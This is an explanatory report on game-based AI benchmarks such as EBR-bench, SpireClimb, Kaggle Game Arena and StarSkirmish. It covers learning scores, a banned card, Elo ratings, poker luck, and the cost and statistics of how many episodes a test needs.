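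A person can't forget eight playthroughs and start again, so Epoch calculates the human learning score differently. It takes the best score from a person's last two playthroughs and subtracts the best from their first two. This could make people look like faster learners than they are, because they knew that the early playthroughs did not count and might have used them to experiment. Epoch found no one in its transcripts who treated an early playthrough as a throwaway, and it expects first attempts at such a difficult game to go badly anyway. Still, people play differently when they are exploring in earnest than when they want the highest score right away, so a model with the same learning score as a person may have learned more.

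### July 2026: practice makes no difference

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, 2026) reported the first results on 1 July, before Epoch introduced the learning score. Models played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the expert's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

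Ou and Burnham trace the low scores mainly to fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A careless player therefore runs out of time. The deck has 24 cards, and the published figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

The 1 presumably stands for the card a player draws each round.

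| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The two models had about half as many rounds as the expert to pursue objectives. They often went straight for an objective and left nearby creatures free to attack them, and they were still doing this after 30 playthroughs.

The models also used their practice poorly. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 broad types. The strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest, so trying several is one of the best uses of a playthrough that doesn't count. But each model's most-used type made up between 50% and 100% of its practice playthroughs. The older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In some runs,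 Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

One possible explanation was that the models took bad notes. To test this, Ou and Burnham gave them a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. Scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, but remained well below the expert's. Bad notes were therefore only part of the problem, and the models also struggled to act on good advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the first may not have been specific enough. This makes it less certain how much of the problem was bad notes.

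Ou and Burnham read the results as evidence that models are still fairly limited by what their training covered. They also warn that they may have missed a straightforward way to get better play. They tried letting the models run code and using the coding tools Claude Code and Codex as harnesses, but neither improved play significantly.

### The audit

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to examine this first version at the end of July. The auditors praised the game as a test and found one bug in the engine, which Epoch fixed in August. They were more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning. They thought it "may measure continual learning" but gave the models too little help to show what they could do. They gave no overall verdict because their review format was not yet standardised.

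| What the auditors suggested | What Epoch did |
|---|---|
| Turn off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Compared ten playthroughs with two instead, because the test would be impractical without notes and compaction |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly, since they left contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in them | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability |
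| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because the extra ones cost a lot and had little effect |
| Warn agents before compaction and time it to suit the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the ability |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, to test models with the memory systems their makers provide |

Epoch's replies make sense if the aim is to measure how well a model learns with ordinary support, and Epoch acknowledges that EBR-bench probably does not measure the most that models could learn. The July results are therefore evidence only that the models did not learn the game under these conditions, and they leave open whether the models could learn it under others.

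Test conditions had a large effect on scores. In August, Epoch compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of each model's maximum. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points (2.8 objectives) higher, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points (2.5 objectives) lower. Changing this one setting could therefore affect scores as much as eight playthroughs of practice did for several later models.

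Comparing ten playthroughs with two also only partly answers the auditors' first question, as Epoch concedes. The comparison shows whether practice helped, but not whether the benefit came from the notes or the compaction summaries. Epoch could test this by giving the notes from a finished run to a fresh copy of the model and letting it play twice.

### September: Astra and the banned card

In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises this researcher's reports. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's strategy, including managing fatigue and planning efficient routes. Earlier models had used it too, but none had made such full use of it.

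On 22 September Epoch banned the card, removing it from both the game and the reference material. The main argument for the ban is that Epoch wants to measure how well a model learns the whole game, but with the card available, the result depended largely on whether the model found "one weird trick". The learning score also becomes useless if a model gets a perfect 21 objectives in its first two playthroughs, because it cannot improve with practice.

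The argument against changing the rules is that finding a powerful, legal strategy is a large part of learning an unfamiliar game. Epoch calls the approach legitimate, and the best of its human participants used the same card. All the models had access to the card, but only Astra worked out its full value. Changing the rules after a model has done well also sets an awkward precedent, since the next strong model may find another card that is almost as powerful.

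The ban also makes the human reference harder to use. The participants played between 15 July and 15 August, when the card was still legal, and the top human score of 21 came from a player who used it. A model that scores below 21 without the card is not necessarily a worse player than that person. Having a few of the participants play again without the card would show how much the reference should change.

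Epoch plans to test new models both with and without the card, although only the result without it counts for the leaderboard. Publishing both results would answer most of the objections to the ban. It would be especially useful to know whether Astra needed practice to discover the trick. If it did as well with two playthroughs as with ten, it probably worked out the card's value from the rules. If it needed several attempts, the perfect scores are evidence of the kind of learning that EBR-bench was built to detect.

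The ban probably did not make older results misleading, because Epoch tested several other leading models without the card and their scores did not change significantly. Other revisions make comparisons over time harder. In July, Epoch averaged scores over the last fifth of the playthroughs, but at the end of that month it switched to the better of the last two playthroughs. For a few weeks from August, it also ran each model at two compaction settings and kept the better result. Epoch mostly runs newer models at only one setting, which puts them at a slight disadvantage.

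In the same September update, Epoch added a second harness in which one agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game. The researchers had seen models keep trying the same strategy and hoped that several agents would explore more. Results from this harness don't count for the leaderboard either.

### Autumn: practice starts to help

By October, practice had begun to help. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from having ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch had also noticed that more capable models took better notes.

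In a later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives, unless that gain came from a setting Ou does not count.

The smaller gains could be chance. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of three objectives between runs. With five runs of ten playthroughs and five runs of two, the learning score would have a standard error of about 1.9 objectives, so a gain of two could easily be chance, while a gain of five would be fairly convincing. Models from different companies also improved at around the same time, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

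The comparison with people needs some care, because learning is scored differently for people and models, and the human participants could use the banned card. But the July finding that practice made no difference clearly no longer holds for the best models.

As with ARC-AGI-3, companies may have trained their newer models on similar games. Ou and Burnham thought in July that such training could improve performance. Training on Earthborne Rangers itself is less likely to explain the gains, because it should mainly raise the score in the first two playthroughs and leave less room to improve with practice.

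### SpireClimb: easy wins and hard ones

Epoch's other card-game test uses Slay the Spire, a game that models have good prior knowledge of. The player fights a series of monsters with a deck of cards and adds new cards along the way. Each turn, the player draws a hand and has limited energy for playing cards. Between fights, the player chooses a path on a branching map. A player who dies starts again from the beginning, with new random fights and rewards.

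*AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, October 2026) introduced SpireClimb, which has agents play complete runs of the game and reports how many they win. Agents must operate the game on screen for long stretches without help. The table shows results from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and the human figures are estimates.

| Player | Original, base difficulty | Original, hardest difficulty | Sequel, hardest difficulty |
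|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 20% | – |
| Top human players | – | about 85% | about 95% |

Six months earlier, the leading models had struggled to win at all. The best models now have almost no room left to improve at base difficulty, so that setting can no longer separate them. The hardest setting still can, because the tested models other than Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol won almost none of their runs there.

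Testing at two difficulties also helps explain the failures. Astra could hardly have won 98% of its runs at base difficulty if it had trouble reading the cards or clicking on them, so its drop to 17% at the hardest difficulty must come mainly from its decisions. A mediocre deck is much less likely to win there than at base difficulty.

*『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a study of recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, playing at the hardest difficulty. It reports that the models had particular trouble in the second half of a run and died because they played too safely. The most dangerous early fights also bring some of the best rewards, so a player who avoids them stays healthy for a while but may reach the later bosses with a deck too weak to beat them.

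GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over Astra at the hardest difficulty is only three percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce even if each model had played 100 runs.

### The sequel as a check on prior knowledge

Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, and players have written a great deal about which cards to take and how to beat each boss. Much of this advice is probably in models' training data, and it can help them play even though every run is random.

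Slay the Spire 2 provided a check on how much models relied on prior knowledge in the original, because it came out in March 2026 and they had seen far less about it. If their success in the original had come entirely from memorised advice, they should have done very badly in the sequel, but Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest difficulty. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original did not come solely from prior knowledge.

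The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so this doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better. つきひ (2026), in *「Slay the Spire 2」のアセンション10は，最高難度に近いらしい*, notes that the sequel's difficulty scale appears to end at around level 10, while the original's goes up to 20. Top human players also win more often in the sequel.

The human figures allow a rough correction. A win rate of 85% means about 5.7 wins for every loss, and 95% means 19, so top players' odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel. Astra's 17% in the original is about 0.2 wins per loss. If its odds rose by the same factor, it would win about 41% of its runs in the sequel:

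0.17 / 0.83 × 3.35 ≈ 0.69 wins per loss, and 0.69 / 1.69 ≈ 0.41

The actual 35% is slightly lower than predicted, which would fit a small benefit from knowing the original better. But the human win rates are estimates, and the easier setting may not help people and models equally. If top players win 93% in the sequel instead of 95%, the prediction for Astra falls to about 32%, and the apparent benefit disappears. The calculation is therefore too imprecise to measure a small effect, though it can rule out a collapse in performance on the sequel.

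The sequel is also an imperfect check because it is not a completely new game. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of an early trial, ndwang explains that the sequel keeps the original's core loop. Much of the advice about the original, such as keeping a deck small and coherent, should therefore carry over. By October, players had also had seven months to write about the sequel itself, and the newest models' training data may include some of that writing.

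The sequel also keeps changing. In November it was still in early access, meaning its developers were selling it while they finished it. Holmes (2026), in *Slay the Spire 2 just got its third major update*, reports that the latest patch added new items and adjusted the game's balance. Such changes make old guides less reliable, which is useful for a test of reasoning. But win rates from October and the following spring may come from noticeably different games, so researchers comparing models over time have to test them all on the same version.

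A stricter check would be to change the original game's cards and monsters while keeping its overall difficulty the same. The models' training data would then cover the genre but not the new details, and any drop in win rate would show how much training data about the original details had helped.

### Three wins against six

Even strong players lose some runs to bad luck, so it takes many runs to measure a win rate reliably. Those runs can be expensive. In the early trial of the sequel, ndwang spent $100 to have Claude play for one evening.

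AgenticSTS, another test of language-model agents that uses Slay the Spire, shows how little we can conclude from a small number of runs. In one comparison, an agent won three of ten runs with one setup and six of ten with another. With only ten runs per setup, even a difference this large could be due to luck.

To see how easily chance could produce it, suppose that the two setups are equally good. There were nine wins in 20 runs, and luck alone decided which setup got them. The probability that the first setup gets k of the nine wins is

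C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Nine wins cannot divide equally, so the most even results are four against five and five against four. Each has a probability of about 0.315, or 0.63 together. Every other result is at least as uneven as three against six. The probability of such a result is therefore about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

This is the p-value of the comparison. Two equally good setups would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, so the result is hardly any evidence that one is better. It isn't evidence that they are equal either, because setups with true win rates of 30% and 60% would often produce a similar result. With 40 runs each, the same proportions would give 12 wins against 24, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

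### Amber Eye's 13.8 million games

A specialised program does much better than any language model at the hardest difficulty. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, presents a program that won 90 of 100 runs at that difficulty, including 19 in a row. It always plays the Ironclad, one of the game's characters.

The program works like AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned to judge positions by playing. It played some 13.8 million games in about a month on its developer's desktop computer, or about five every second. A person who took an hour for each game would need nearly 1,600 years to play as many. After training, the program also searches up to 262,000 possible positions before each move, so a game takes 30 to 60 minutes.

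The 100 test runs took place in the real game, and 8e9f published videos of all of them, including the losses. Unlike Antithesis's NetHack search, the program did not know the seed, so it could not look up which cards would come next.

A hundred runs give a much better estimate than ten, but the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. That range includes the estimated 85% for top human players, so the result doesn't show that Amber Eye is better than they are. If the human estimate covers other characters as well as the Ironclad, the two figures are not directly comparable.

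AlphaDefect, a similar program for the sequel, can win 80% of its runs at difficulty level 10, according to an interview with one of its researchers (Kaneko, 2026, *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*). This is more than twice Astra's rate at the sequel's hardest difficulty.

A player who didn't know what was coming could have won at least 90 of Amber Eye's 100 runs. Bad luck therefore cannot be the main reason Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lose about four-fifths of their SpireClimb runs at the hardest difficulty, unless the Ironclad is far easier to win with than the characters they played.

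But Amber Eye's higher win rate reflects a different ability, which is mastering Slay the Spire through an enormous amount of practice and a fast search. Amber Eye cannot play Earthborne Rangers, and it would need a new simulator and more training to play even Slay the Spire's sequel, which has new cards and monsters. Astra's lower win rate shows how far a general-purpose model gets by combining what it has read with reasoning during play. Astra also plays Portal, NetHack and the ARC-AGI-3 games.

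Amber Eye learned almost everything it knows about Slay the Spire by adjusting its network over millions of its own games, so contamination from written guides is not a concern. A model in EBR-bench has eight practice playthroughs and must put what it learns into written notes that it can reread later. A model that gains five objectives this way has learned far less about its game than Amber Eye has, but from less than a millionth as many games.

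## Kaggle Game Arena: models playing against each other

In Kaggle Game Arena, models play against each other, so the test gets harder as they improve. A single-player card game stays equally hard, so a strong enough model eventually wins nearly every run. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with chess in August 2025. Google added poker and Werewolf, a party game about finding hidden enemies, in February 2026 (*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

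The launch event was a knockout tournament among eight models. Each match had at most four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, and Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won. One of the people behind the platform wrote in a launch post, quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, that models were playing games "not very well" at the time.

The organisers keep such exhibitions separate from the ranking, which is based on matches between every pair of models. Google promised more than a hundred matches per pair, but the published chess ranking uses 40.

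### Illegal moves

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness for the first three games, which gives the models only text and no tools. In chess, the prompt contains the position, the moves so far and an instruction to play the strongest move, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the harness tells the model that the move was illegal but not why. If three more tries also fail, the model loses the game. In poker, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check if the rules allow one, and otherwise a fold. A Werewolf player that keeps giving unreadable answers misses a turn.

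Keeping track of the board is therefore part of the test. In games between models from early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always averaged more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was leaving the king in check.

The models may have played the early moves partly from memory. They all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers added a version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, so it did not depend on one familiar opening. This result is weaker evidence against recall in general, because the other popular openings are probably in the models' training data too.

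### From results to ratings

Game Arena turns results into Elo ratings, a system from competitive chess. If A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the share of the points that A can expect is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and A's expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 0.562) ≈ 0.64. Only the difference in ratings matters, so the result is the same for ratings of 1,300 and 1,200 as for 300 and 200.

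The formula also shows why a four-game match is a poor basis for a ranking. If no game is drawn, a player rated 100 points higher than its opponent has about a 14% chance of losing the match and a 32% chance of tying it 2–2.

To find the ratings, Game Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = γa / (γa + γb)

The rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, which turns this into the Elo formula. A computer calculates the strengths that best fit all the results at once. With only two players and a score of 64 to 36, the ratio of their strengths would be 64/36 ≈ 1.78, and their ratings would differ by 400 × log₁₀ 1.78 ≈ 100 points.

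Werewolf needs a different method because its eight players form two unequal teams. Under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of trial games in which one model played every role. The organisers changed the rules until that figure fell to 57%, and they compare models' win rates separately for each role.

### The standings in November 2026

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest published ranking, which covers 39 models and 147,015 matches up to 11 November. The ten games included are five board games, three two-player games with hidden information and two team games. The ranking excludes Werewolf. Each game has the same total weight, although poker has more than three times as many matches as chess.

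The number of matches between two models now depends on how close their ratings are. The maximum per pair is 40 matches in most games and 200 in poker, where each match has 100 hands. Pairs within 40 rating points play almost the maximum, and pairs at least 500 points apart play about 15% of it.

| Model | Combined rating | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | 0 | – |
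| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | 613 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | 907 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 716 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 488 | 412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (last overall) | 78 | 450 | 96 | – |

In each individual game, the weakest model gets 0. The combined ratings have a margin of error of about ±7 points, so Carbon is clearly ahead, but Argon and Fable 5.2 could be in either order. The top three have no poker results because the poker data end on 8 October.

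Carbon came first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines on a grid to complete squares. The combined ratings predict that Carbon would take about 60% of the points against Fable 5.2, but the Dots and Boxes ratings predict less than 1%. The Dots and Boxes result could come from a technical fault or from bad play, and transcripts of the games could show which.

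Plomecka and colleagues also turn the results into profiles of six abilities, using experts' ratings of how much each game demands of each ability. Carbon is at the upper end for all six, including spatial reasoning, for which the experts rated Dots and Boxes 4 out of 5. Averaging over games hides Carbon's failure at Dots and Boxes, much as averaging hides failures in SmartPlay.

### No answer key, but no fixed scale

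Ratings from matches have two advantages. Nobody needs to know the best move in a position, because the result shows who played better. There is also usually no maximum score, so a stronger model can rise above the current leader. The exceptions are games simple enough to play perfectly. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win, so two perfect players who took turns going first would each win half the games.

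The main weakness of a rating is that it depends on which other models are in the pool. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 when the ranking grew from 23 models to 39, although neither the model nor its harness had changed. Plomecka and colleagues keep the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed, so GPT-5.5 fell relative to other older models. If one number described each model's strength exactly, new opponents would change the gaps between older models only by chance. GPT-5.5 probably did worse against the newcomers than its old rating predicted.

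The harness matters here too. Eight models received an updated harness between the two rankings, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, enough to raise its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%. Some of these gains may come from the new opponents, since the ratings of models whose harness didn't change also moved by up to 27 points.

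A single rating scale also cannot represent a cycle. Suppose that A beats B in 60% of their games, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. If each pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating however many games they play, and those equal ratings wrongly predict an even result for every pair.

However, some cycles arise only by chance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of about two cycles in samples of 1,000 Werewolf games, but none in the full set of 31,472.

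Even without a cycle, models with nearly equal ratings can have opposite strengths. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart in the ranking of 23 models. In checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus won 54 of their games, lost 13 and drew one. But Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches. Someone choosing between the two would learn more from their results in each game than from the combined rating.

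### Luck in poker

A weak poker player with good cards can easily beat a strong one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measure poker results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won per 100 hands. GPT-5.2, the best of their ten models, won 47, or just under half a big blind per hand. Since players start each hand with 100 big blinds and can lose them all, one unlucky hand can cancel the profit from hundreds of others.

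To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers deal the same 100 hands twice, and the models swap seats and cards the second time. Some luck remains because the hands play out differently once the models make different bets. Each pair also plays 20,000 hands in total, or 180,000 per model.

Mirroring improves precision only modestly. In the later ranking, accounting for it narrows the margin of error in poker by about 10%, as much as playing about 23% more matches would. Most of the precision therefore comes from the large number of hands.

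Even after 180,000 hands, the 95% ranges for Grok 4 (15 to 39 big blinds, with an average of 27) and Claude Opus 4.5 (12 to 24) overlapped. PokerBattle, an earlier tournament between language models, had about 3,800 hands per model. If its results varied as much from hand to hand, its ranges would have been about seven times as wide, or roughly 80 big blinds on either side of the average. Nine of the ten models in Game Arena were within 66 big blinds of each other, so a tournament of PokerBattle's size could hardly have ranked them.

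Grok 4's result also depends on the scoring method. It finished third by chips won, but it beat only three of its nine opponents in more than half of their matches. It made much of its profit through large wins over weak opponents, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by far the biggest loser. The newer ranking counts only which model is ahead after 100 hands, so large wins have less influence.

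### What chess engines add

Carbon's chess rating of 1,648 means it is 1,648 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest model in that game. The rating is not comparable with a human player's 1,648, which comes from a different pool. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe connecting the two scales by having models play Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at several levels of known strength. They consider the result approximate, and less reliable for models outside the range of those levels.

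Stockfish can also show where models go wrong. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used it to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move. The models' chances were roughly equal in the opening and diverged in the middlegame, where the models could rely less on familiar moves.

Specialised programs have set a high standard in several of these games. A program solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play leads to a draw, and Libratus had beaten top poker professionals by 2018. A language model that loses to such a program is less skilled at that game, but not necessarily bad at planning in general, since a specialised player such as Amber Eye owes its strength to search and practice in a single game. The loss also doesn't show what the model could achieve with tools. A model that could run Stockfish would not have to find the moves itself, and one that programs well might write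 its own engine.

### StarSkirmish: writing the player

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests that last ability with the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each model has one hour to write a bot, a program that then plays the game without further help from the model. The model starts with a bot that can only gather minerals, the source code of three demonstration bots, and tools for running practice games and reading the logs. It has no internet access.

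When models play StarCraft directly, as in Orak, they can lose because they answer slowly. A StarSkirmish bot can react at the game's own speed, but the model has to anticipate situations and write code to handle them. The score therefore reflects programming, debugging and the use of practice games more than decisions during a match. Models' scores also track their results on olympiad programming problems, which fits this interpretation.

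In Game Arena, an average chess game costs about $8 in model use and a poker match about $35. StarSkirmish matches are cheaper because the models write bots beforehand, and the bots play without model calls. The main expense is the hour of programming. Each model writes five bots in separate runs, and each bot plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, which makes 1,170 games per model.

The first version of StarSkirmish used Elo ratings, but McPheeters replaced them with the average win rate against the fixed opponents. Adding a new model no longer changes the older scores, so results from different years are easier to compare. However, scores are capped at 100, which a future model could reach. Game Arena could get some of the same stability without a cap by adding a few fixed programs to its pool.

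GPT-6 Astra came first but won only 7% of its games against the three best human-written bots. GPT-6.1 Sol came second and cost just over a tenth as much per run as Astra. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. But there were only nine models, and those that program better may also choose harder opponents, so this does not show that the practice caused the better results. Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

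Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart after 234 games each, so the difference probably comes mostly from the programs themselves. More matches would measure Argon's five bots more precisely, but a better estimate of how well Argon writes bots would require more one-hour runs.

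## How many games and how many episodes a test can afford

More runs give a better estimate, but every run costs money. Designers of a test can spend it on more games, more episodes of each game or longer episodes. The cost of testing one model is

cost = games × episodes per game × steps per episode × calls per step × price per call

Under SmartPlay's published limits, the cost of testing a model can differ greatly between games. Each model plays the bandit game 20 times at 50 steps a game, for a total of 1,000 steps. Rock-paper-scissors also takes 1,000 steps, the Tower of Hanoi up to 300, Minecraft up to 4,000 and Messenger up to 12,800. Crafter's 10 games of up to 10,000 steps each can take 100,000, more than five times as many as the other games together. The harness makes two calls per step, so at one cent per call, the bandit game would cost $20 and Crafter up to $2,000. To limit the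 number of calls, Wu and colleagues tested only seven of the suite's 20 or so settings.

The number of steps also depends on the player. An agent that dies early in Crafter takes few steps, so testing costs more as models get better at surviving. In puzzle games, a better player can finish sooner and cost less. According to ARC Prize, a run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness cost $49,791 with no reasoning, nearly twice the $26,098 it cost with the most reasoning.

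Testing people on short games costs much less than testing a model. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's maximum-effort run cost about $475 per game. At those rates, a hundred human attempts would cost less than three of Astra's. SmartPlay based its human reference for Crafter on only three games, and cost is a poor reason for using so few.

### Why long episodes cost so much

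The price per call usually rises during an episode because the harness has to send the history again with every call. If each step adds a tokens and the harness sends the whole history, an episode of T steps requires the model to read

a + 2a + 3a + … + Ta = a × T(T + 1) / 2 tokens

Doubling the length of a long episode therefore roughly quadruples its cost. The table assumes 500 new tokens per step and the $10 per million input tokens that MindStudio lists for GPT-6 Astra. It leaves out the cost of the model's answers.

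| Length of episode | Whole history sent | Last 16 steps sent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2.5 million tokens, $25 | 0.7 million tokens, $7 |
| 1,000 steps | 250 million tokens, $2,500 | 7.9 million tokens, $79 |

Ten times as many steps cost about ten times as much if each call includes a limited history, but about a hundred times as much if it includes the whole history. Context compaction also stops the price per call from growing without limit, by shortening the history whenever it reaches a set size.

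Providers reduce the cost of a long history by charging less for cached input, which is text they processed in an earlier call. KOCPC, a technology site, reports that Astra's Portal run used about 434.8 million tokens, of which more than 426.4 million were cached input. That is about 130,000 tokens for each of the 3,336 tool calls. At the full input price, the run would have cost at least $4,348, but its estimated cost was $571.18, or 17 cents per tool call. The cached tokens therefore cost at most about $1.14 per million, nearly 90% below the full price. Even with caching, the cost grows with the square of the run's length if the harness never shortens the history.

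### How many episodes a win rate needs

If an agent wins a share p of n independent episodes, the standard error of its win rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of repeated tests, an agent's true win rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. If an agent wins five of ten episodes, the standard error is √(0.25 / 10) = 0.158, so the margin is about ±31 percentage points. Its true win rate could plausibly be as low as 20% or as high as 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes, so it is still about ±10 points with 100 episodes.

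Comparing two models takes more episodes, since both win rates are uncertain. A common formula for the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference between two equally good models at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For true win rates of 50% and 60%, the result is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 episodes. The table compares the cost per model at two prices per episode, $8 for an average chess game in Game Arena and the price of the Portal run.

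| True win rates | Episodes per model | Cost at $8 each | Cost at $571 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | $288 | $21,000 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | $728 | $52,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $3,080 | $220,000 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | $12,496 | $892,000 |

At 24 hours per run, playing 385 Portal runs one after another would also take more than a year. Some published rankings depend on even smaller gaps, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's three-point lead over Astra in Slay the Spire. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 2,600 runs per model.

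A single run can be misleading. In Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Haiku 4.5 Playing Text Adventures*, the model's first run was far better than those of earlier models. The blogger found this suspicious and ran the test again, and the results were still good but much less remarkable. The second run was sensible, but checking only surprising results introduces a bias, because an unlucky run that looks ordinary goes unchecked. It is better to decide on the number of runs beforehand.

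### More games or more episodes

Most suites report an average over games, which people usually read as a sign of how well the model would play similar games outside the suite. That average can be misleading because the suite happens to include games the model is good at, or because the model was lucky in the episodes it played.

Suppose that a model's true average score varies from game to game with a standard deviation of B, and that its scores on repeated episodes of one game vary with a standard deviation of W. If the suite has G games, chosen at random, and n episodes of each, then

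variance of the suite average = B² / G + W² / (G × n)

The first term depends only on the number of games, and the second only on the total number of episodes, G × n. If that total is fixed, the best plan is therefore to play as many games as possible, even if that means playing each only once.

Realistic values are B = 0.30 and W = 0.40. GPT-4-0613's six SmartPlay scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, and an agent that wins 20% or 80% of its episodes has a standard deviation of exactly 0.40. With 100 episodes to spend, the results are:

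| Plan | Variance from the choice of games | Variance from luck in play | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 games × 20 episodes | 0.0180 | 0.0016 | 0.14 |
| 20 games × 5 episodes | 0.0045 | 0.0016 | 0.08 |
| 50 games × 2 episodes | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 0.06 |
| 100 games × 1 episode | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 0.05 |

With only five games, even a million episodes would leave a standard error of 0.13, because repeating the same games cannot show how the model would do on others.

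This argument doesn't apply when the test is meant to measure performance on particular games. A company that wants to know how often an agent can finish its new game doesn't need results from 50 other games. The first term then disappears, and precision on each game depends on the number of episodes played. The standard error for one game is 0.09 with twenty episodes and 0.28 with two.

Breadth also matters less when two models play the same games and the question is which is better. If both find the same games hard, those differences cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Let D be the standard deviation, from game to game, of the gap between the two models. The variance of the difference between their averages is then

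D² / G + 2W² / (G × n)

If the gap is the same in every game, D is zero, and five games with 20 episodes each give the same standard error as 50 games with two episodes each, 0.057. The gap often varies from game to game, as it did between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Game Arena. With D = 0.20, the standard error is 0.11 for five games and 0.06 for 50, so more games are better for a general comparison.

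New games can also be expensive to build. If a game costs c to build and an episode costs e to play, the most precise use of the budget is

n = (W / B) × √(c / e) episodes per game

Suppose a game costs $900 to build. If an episode costs $1, the formula gives 40 episodes per game, because replaying an existing game is cheaper than building another. If an episode costs $100, it gives four. The cost of building a game can also be split across all the models tested on it. With eight models, each one's share is about $112, and at $100 an episode the formula gives between one and two episodes per game.

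The calculation assumes that the games are a random sample, but a carefully chosen set can do better. Atari-5, for example, predicts results on 57 games from five. Choosing games this way requires earlier results from many players on the full set, which new suites don't have. A measure such as the interquartile mean can also give a steadier estimate from the same runs, but no measure can show how a model would do on a kind of game it never played.

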